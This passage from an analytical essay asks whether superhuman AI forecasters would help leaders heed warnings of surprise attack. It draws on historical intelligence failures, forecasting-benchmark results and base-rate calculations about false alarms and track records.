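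Participants also made the same kind of decision repeatedly, up to 160 times, and the trivia players soon found out which AI had been right. A leader may face one or two decisions about a coming war in a lifetime. The finance experiment gave no feedback, which is closer to a leader's situation, but nobody in it was trying to deceive the participants or their adviser. Most of the research also uses people with no special knowledge of the task, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

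Interviews with professionals come closer to real stakes, though they record what people say they do, not what they do. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and public services, or who studied people in those fields. Several complained that they could not see how an AI had reached its answer. One described defence lawyers who could once cross-examine an expert about whether a client would reoffend and now received only a score. Interviewees also worried about having to justify a mistake caused by an algorithm. They were more positive about chatbots, which they could question as Nimitz had questioned Layton and Rochefort before Midway.

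People hold on to a mistake when another adviser supports it. This result is the most likely to apply to heads of government, because they have many advisers and some of them will usually agree with the leader.

### AI for strategic warning

Governments have for some time wanted AI to help with warning. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed officials, academics and companies. They concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises.

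They identified two main obstacles. The first was a shortage of data, because wars are rare and governments and researchers have recorded them inconsistently. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a surprise attack is not just a larger border incident. The second was that crises often depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive or hide their intentions. Putin hid his plan to invade Ukraine even from his deputy chief of staff, so a model trained on what Russian officials said and did might have missed it too.

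Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed that Britain and the United States work together in three phases:

1. Agree on common standards for data about conflicts, and fill the gaps.
2. Build a set of separate models whose results analysts can compare, treating each result as one more piece of evidence.
3. Combine what they learn in a single simulation, and run it thousands of times to see how conflicts might break out.

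They did not expect this to reveal the day of an attack. They thought AI would be most useful for tracking signs of rising risk and working out what might follow a sudden shock.

The plan deals with the first obstacle better than the second. It includes collecting data on leaders' beliefs and ways of reasoning, but these can change. A database of Sadat's beliefs compiled in early 1972 would have contained the main claim of the Concept, from an excellent source, but would have been out of date by the end of the year. The report also mentions two apparent successes, a company's reported prediction of the invasion of Ukraine and a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks. Both are hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the systems raised.

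### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasting has improved greatly since that report. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional human forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to show that the humans were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

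*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

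The other main comparison is ForecastBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, including one on armed conflict. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

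Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. The objection does not affect the Metaculus results, where humans and AI systems competed in the same season. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that forecasters can see the market's own price on ForecastBench's market questions, and that none of the 527 that had taken part by August reliably beat it. A system could do well on those questions by copying the price, which would not help a leader facing a danger that nobody was betting on.

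Good average scores can also hide poor performance on rare events. The British researcher who denied every year that war was coming would have had a good average score. ForecastBench ranks forecasters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they give and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Suppose one of 100 border crises ends in an attack. A forecaster who always puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent scores 0.0099. A second forecaster, who gives 30 per cent before the real attack and 1 per cent otherwise, scores 0.0050. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent, but only the second forecaster gave a useful warning.

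Most ForecastBench questions that had produced results also covered short periods, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Such questions are a better test of tactical warning than of strategic warning. Tournament forecasters also answer questions that someone has already chosen. American analysts in late 1941 were asking where in Southeast Asia Japan would strike, so an accurate answer would not have mentioned Hawaii.

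Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how well it will do on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, which asks what will happen if something else happens first. Leaders who receive a warning need answers to these questions most. Stalin wanted to know whether Hitler would attack, but also whether mobilising would provoke an attack. Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently.

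## What the history predicts for superhuman advice

Leaders have disbelieved accurate warnings for several different reasons, and superhuman advice would remove only some of them.

### What a better adviser would fix

In several cases the evidence existed but almost nobody put it together. V. compared Hamas's exercises with its attack plan in 2023, but hardly anyone else in Israeli intelligence did. In 1973, Aman found a separate innocent explanation for each of the Egyptian build-up, the Syrian build-up and the Soviet evacuation. An AI that read every report and weighed them together should make far fewer mistakes like these. It would also be fast, whereas Churchill's telegram took at least two weeks to reach Stalin, and Israel's head of operations heard about the activated SIM cards in Gaza five hours late.

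These gains depend on what agencies let the AI see. Officers in Washington did not show Kimmel Tokyo's request for a grid of Pearl Harbor, and a government that guarded its secrets as closely could withhold them from an AI too. Better reasoning also cannot replace evidence that nobody collected. In the invented calculation for Pearl Harbor, an analyst who combined the best available clues put the chance of a raid at only 24 per cent.

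Fear would distort the advice less, since an AI has no career to lose and cannot be arrested. But officials would still decide which questions to ask it and which answers to show the leader. A leader who disliked an AI's answers could also replace it with a more agreeable one. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, after the council wrote a memo that contradicted the government's case for deporting Venezuelan immigrants (Fortune, 2026).

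### What accuracy would leave in place

No adviser can use evidence to tell a coming attack from another explanation that fits the evidence equally well. In the invented calculation about Stalin, reports of the German build-up left the chance of an attack at 19 per cent, because an ultimatum explained them equally well. A perfect reasoner with the same prior and reports would have reached the same figure. A better adviser might have started from a better prior, or looked for evidence that fits only an attack. Before some attacks, though, even the most accurate possible estimate will be low, so a leader can believe it and still wait.

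Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, list several reasons why events surprise decision-makers who were warned. The warning may have come too early, the event may have seemed improbable, or they may have been busy with more immediate threats. They may also have ignored the experts because the possibility did not fit their agenda. A more accurate AI could predict the timing of an attack more precisely, which would help with warnings that come too early, but leaders would still be busy with more immediate threats.

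The reasons behind superhuman advice would also be harder to reveal than those behind most intelligence. Churchill could have told Stalin about Enigma if he had been willing to take the risk. But an AI might reach its estimate by combining thousands of weak clues in a way nobody can follow, so declassifying them all would not show a leader why they point to war.

Precautions would still have downsides, and what the leader stands to lose can differ from what the country does. A former US intelligence officer who now runs intelligence for a large company argues in The Cipher Brief that the recipient, not the analysis, is usually the bottleneck. Officials are visibly penalised for acting on a false alarm, but share the blame with many others for ignoring a true one. Suppose an alert does the country 1 unit of harm and would avert 50 units if an attack came. The alert is then worthwhile if the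 chance of attack is above 2 per cent. If a needless alert does 1 unit of harm to the leader's reputation, and he expects to bear only 5 units of blame for an attack, he will want the chance to be above about 17 per cent before he orders an alert.

The officer adds that many decision-makers do not know how to turn a probability into a decision, and that nobody has the job of turning warnings into action. His company took his team's warning seriously in early 2022 and moved its people before Russia invaded Ukraine, whereas governments imposed their strongest sanctions only afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can easily bring its staff back, while a government that imposes its harshest sanctions early loses them as a threat. But his point about blame seems right. A famous AI might even reverse the incentive, because a leader who ignored it and was wrong would have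 no excuse, so he might follow its advice even when he had good reason to doubt it.

### Brenner's argument about prediction

Joel Brenner, who formerly headed US counterintelligence policy, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting, but argues that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, makes two separate claims: that AI cannot predict reliably enough to prevent surprise, and that it cannot open closed minds.

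Brenner has four main reasons for doubting AI's predictions. Governments lack data about well-guarded targets such as North Korea, and adversaries will corrupt the data they do have. AI learns from the past, so it will tend to miss things that have never happened. The future is not determined, so small errors in observation can ruin a long-range forecast, as they do with the weather. Finally, governments react to each other's moves, so acting on a forecast can change what they do, whereas it doesn't change the weather.

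These are good reasons to think that attacks will sometimes surprise an AI, but they do not show that this will happen as often as it does to people, who face all the same difficulties. The argument that the future is undetermined is also weaker once someone has made a plan. In January 2022 the Americans knew about routes and lists that already existed, so they were partly reporting facts about the present. Later events can still lead the enemy to postpone or cancel an attack, as when Sadat postponed his in May 1973.

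Brenner uses Cuba in 1962 to show the danger of relying on history. American U-2 spy planes did not fly over the island for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never done such a thing. But when the CIA later applied Bayes' rule to the evidence from that time, it put the odds of missiles at even by early October. The analysts who supplied the numbers knew how the crisis had ended, which may have improved the result. Still, a method that gives weight to new reports is less bound by precedent than Brenner suggests. An AI could also have pointed out that flying a plane over Cuba was the quickest way to settle the question.

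The forecasting contests are better evidence, though people disagree about how to interpret them. By summer 2026, AI had nearly caught up with professionals on the Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a finding that many forecasters think AI excels at questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, and struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. The Metaculus results should count for more than these impressions because they measure performance.

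Astral Codex Ten also gives a reason to expect only limited improvement. Always answering 50 per cent earns a Brier score of 0.25, and a perfect score is 0. The professionals on Metaculus beat the 50 per cent answer by 0.13 points, so even a perfect forecaster could improve on them by only another 0.12, and some of that remaining error is probably impossible to remove. A superhuman adviser may therefore be better than the best human experts and still warn of many attacks that never happen.

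### Closed minds

Brenner's claim about closed minds rests on three examples, and an AI might well have helped in two of them. One is Zeira's certainty in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the canal. But Zeira was the adviser, and the leaders depended on him. Golda Meir acted within hours once she had a warning that Aman no longer contradicted, so an AI that reported directly to her might have helped without changing Zeira's mind.

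Brenner also says that senior American officers refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. An AI could run thousands of war games without taking up any officer's time, but someone would still have to read the results. In March 1941, Martin and Bellinger had described the danger accurately, and Hawaii was unprepared anyway.

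The third example supports Brenner better. The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Brenner attributes the surprise to President Donald Trump's certainty that the Iranian government would collapse first. According to Ynet, Gabbard had warned Trump that Iran would probably move to close the strait, and that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a more hardline government to power. Senior aides and Netanyahu told him that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance.

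General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also told Trump in several briefings that Iran could close the strait with mines, drones and missiles, according to Raw Story's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Trump acknowledged the risk but said that Iran would probably give in first. That is less than the certainty Brenner describes. His response was partly disbelief and partly a decision to accept a risk, and only the disbelief counts as dismissing the warning. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later said of the closure, "We planned for it," according to *Missing Intelligence*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

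These accounts come largely from leaks, and people who gave warnings have an incentive to say so after a war goes badly. But the accounts agree that Trump received the advice. Just Security concludes that the intelligence agencies assessed the danger and warned of it, and that the president launched the war anyway, so better analysis or a braver adviser would have changed little.

Other pressures would have affected Trump no matter who advised him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he was still elated by the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His mood resembles the "victory fever" that Rovner saw in earlier leaders. Some officials thought Iran would not want to close the strait and lose its own oil revenue. An AI could have shown that this reasoning was weak, because a government that fears for its survival may care less about revenue. But Trump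 wanted the policy, and Netanyahu's prediction gave him a reason to go ahead.

A leader may also be able to choose among AIs. Brenner expects governments to have several competing systems that seldom agree, and says surprise would become more likely if they did. Agreement would be good evidence if the systems' errors were mostly independent, but dangerous if they had learned from the same data, because they could all make the same mistake. Disagreement is a more obvious danger, because it would let a leader find support for the view he already held, as Zelensky did in early 2022.

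### How long it takes to earn a record

People often trust advisers because of their records, but warnings of attack make a record very hard to earn. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 200. An AI raises the alarm before 90 per cent of attacks and also in 1 per cent of quiet months. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is coming is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.90}{0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 31\%$$

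More than two thirds of this excellent system's alarms would be false, because quiet months are so much more common. If it raised false alarms in only 0.1 per cent of quiet months, an alarm would mean an 82 per cent chance of attack.

To show that its false alarm rate is that low, the AI has to stay silent through many quiet months. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of no false alarm in $n$ quiet months would be $0.999^n$, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 months. It would therefore take about 250 years of silence to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

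| False alarms in quiet months | Chance that an alarm is right | Quiet time without an alarm needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 82% | 250 years |
| 0.01% | 98% | 2,500 years |

A system whose false-alarm rate was exactly 0.1 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of failing this test by raising at least one false alarm. After one false alarm, the required period rises to almost 400 years. Showing that the AI catches at least 90 per cent of attacks would take even longer, about 480 years at one attack every 200 months, because it would have to catch 29 in a row.

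A leader does not need this much proof to act on an alarm. Suppose he thinks the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. An alarm then means about a 45 per cent chance of attack, rising to about 58 per cent if it follows ten quiet years without an alarm. Even a 31 per cent chance would justify many precautions. The lack of a track record matters most for expensive or dangerous measures such as full mobilisation.

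There are faster ways to gather evidence. An AI that watched 50 tense borders for five years would accumulate 3,000 quiet months, but its record would be less informative if it had never faced an enemy as good at deception as Egypt was. Developers could test it on past crises, but it may have learned from its training data how they ended. It could also make eight predictions a day about what a neighbour's army will do next, which would give nearly 3,000 to score within a year. These scores would show whether it understands the army's routine, but they would be weaker evidence of whether it would recognise the day when the routine became a cover for war. Developers also keep replacing their models, and an old model's record is only indirect evidence about a new one.

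An AI's success in other fields can partly make up for its lack of a record in warning of war. A leader should take an AI that has beaten the best human forecasters more seriously than one that has not. But many contest questions are very different from warnings of war. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's supposedly real-world market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Unlike a country planning a surprise attack, neither player was trying to mislead forecasters.

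### Why a proof is easier to believe than a warning

AI's greatest successes have been in mathematics, where people can accept an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes an example from October 2026. The problem known as 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method of solving it needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, roughly as

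$$\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

The hypothesis is therefore false. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other researchers had posted simpler proofs by the time Fortnow wrote, two days after the announcement. He had not verified the proof himself but wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

Nobody could have confirmed this result by trying the method out, because no computer could store a problem large enough to show the improvement. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The result comes with a proof, so people can judge it without a track record.

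A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone must still check that the statement means what people think it means. Szeider did this for the Lean version and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Mathematicians also take a good deal on trust. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, but admits he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones and relied on other readers.

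Checking has also become much faster. OpenAI took 17 hours to translate its 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that this would once have taken 132,800 hours of human work.

Mathematicians can use an AI that fails most of the time because its proofs are easy to check. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, but the failures did little harm, since researchers could discard any proof that did not work. A leader cannot sort warnings this way, because a false warning looks just like a true one until the predicted attack fails to arrive. The AI's success in mathematics is therefore little evidence of how often it would be wrong about a war.

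A warning of attack cannot be proved, because the same evidence could exist without an attack. A leader can check only parts of it. Someone can photograph the bridging equipment or find the field hospital, but inferring the enemy's intention from those facts still requires judgment. The leader must therefore trust the AI's judgment and honesty, which someone checking a mathematical proof in Lean does not need to do.

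### Tests, cheap precautions and persuasion

A superhuman adviser might avoid much of this difficulty by suggesting easy tests, as Rochefort and Holmes did with the message about Midway's water supply. Suppose an alarm has raised the chance of attack to 31 per cent. The AI predicts that if an attack is coming, fuel trucks will probably leave a certain depot on Thursday. A drone would see them 80 per cent of the time before an attack and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If the drone sees them, the chance of attack rises to 88 per cent. If it does not, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. The leader can follow this reasoning even without understanding how the AI reached its original estimate.

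This seems the strongest reply to Brenner's pessimism, since several leaders didn't run tests they could have run. Zeira could have switched on the listening devices, and Stalin could have pressed Berlin to say what concessions it wanted. But Hamas needed few preparations that looked different from training, which left little to test for. An enemy who knows what the AI is looking for can also fake it or hide it, and someone who does not want to learn the answer can refuse to run the test.

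The AI could also recommend precautions that are worth taking even though its warning may be wrong. At a 31 per cent chance of attack, a precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent damage of a little more than three times its cost, and a good planner could probably find many that would prevent more. Brenner himself expects AI to help governments decide where to place limited defences. A leader could then prepare without believing the warning, as Dayan did when he reinforced the Golan. This works less well when every option has serious consequences. Before the war with Iran, for example, Trump had to decide whether to attack, and no precaution could have replaced that decision.

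Some leaders may need experience more than arguments. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures about AI for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Pruet and colleagues suggest letting decision-makers experiment and train with the technology. OpenAI would benefit from this, but the suggestion is sensible because a leader who has questioned an AI through many exercises will have some idea of when it goes wrong.

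An AI could perhaps be more persuasive than any human analyst, and a very persuasive adviser might have convinced Stalin. Brenner thinks very capable AI will be "wonderfully persuasive", and treats this as a danger. The better an AI is at persuading people, the less a leader learns from finding its argument convincing. Suppose a human analyst can make a convincing case for war 60 per cent of the time when war is coming, and 15 per cent of the time when it is not. The analyst's convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If an AI can make one 99 per cent of the time when war is coming and 90 per cent when it is not, the ratio is only 1.1.

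If the leader knows that the AI is honest, he can instead rely on its belief that war is coming. But how much weight that belief deserves depends on the AI's record, which he usually cannot check. If he doubts its honesty, its eloquence may make him more suspicious. Stalin discounted British warnings because Britain wanted him in the war, and a leader could similarly suspect that an AI's developer, or the foreign government that supplied it, was using it to steer him. Colleagues who opposed the AI's advice could easily dismiss any argument they couldn't rebut by saying that the machine can make anything sound right.

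Persuasion also helps only when the advice is correct. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that leaders will defer too readily to AI in deciding whether to go to war, because people tend to trust computer output and mistake fluent language for careful judgment. They also fear that leaders will use AI to avoid responsibility. They underrate language models by describing them as merely predicting the next symbol, since these systems can prove major theorems, but a leader can still defer too much to a very capable system.

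Acting on every alarm can do great harm even if the AI is very accurate. Suppose a leader mobilises fully at every alarm, and each needless mobilisation has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. If 31 per cent of alarms are right, 69 out of 100 will be false, and they will cause about seven unplanned wars. If 82 per cent are right, 18 will be false, and they will cause about two.
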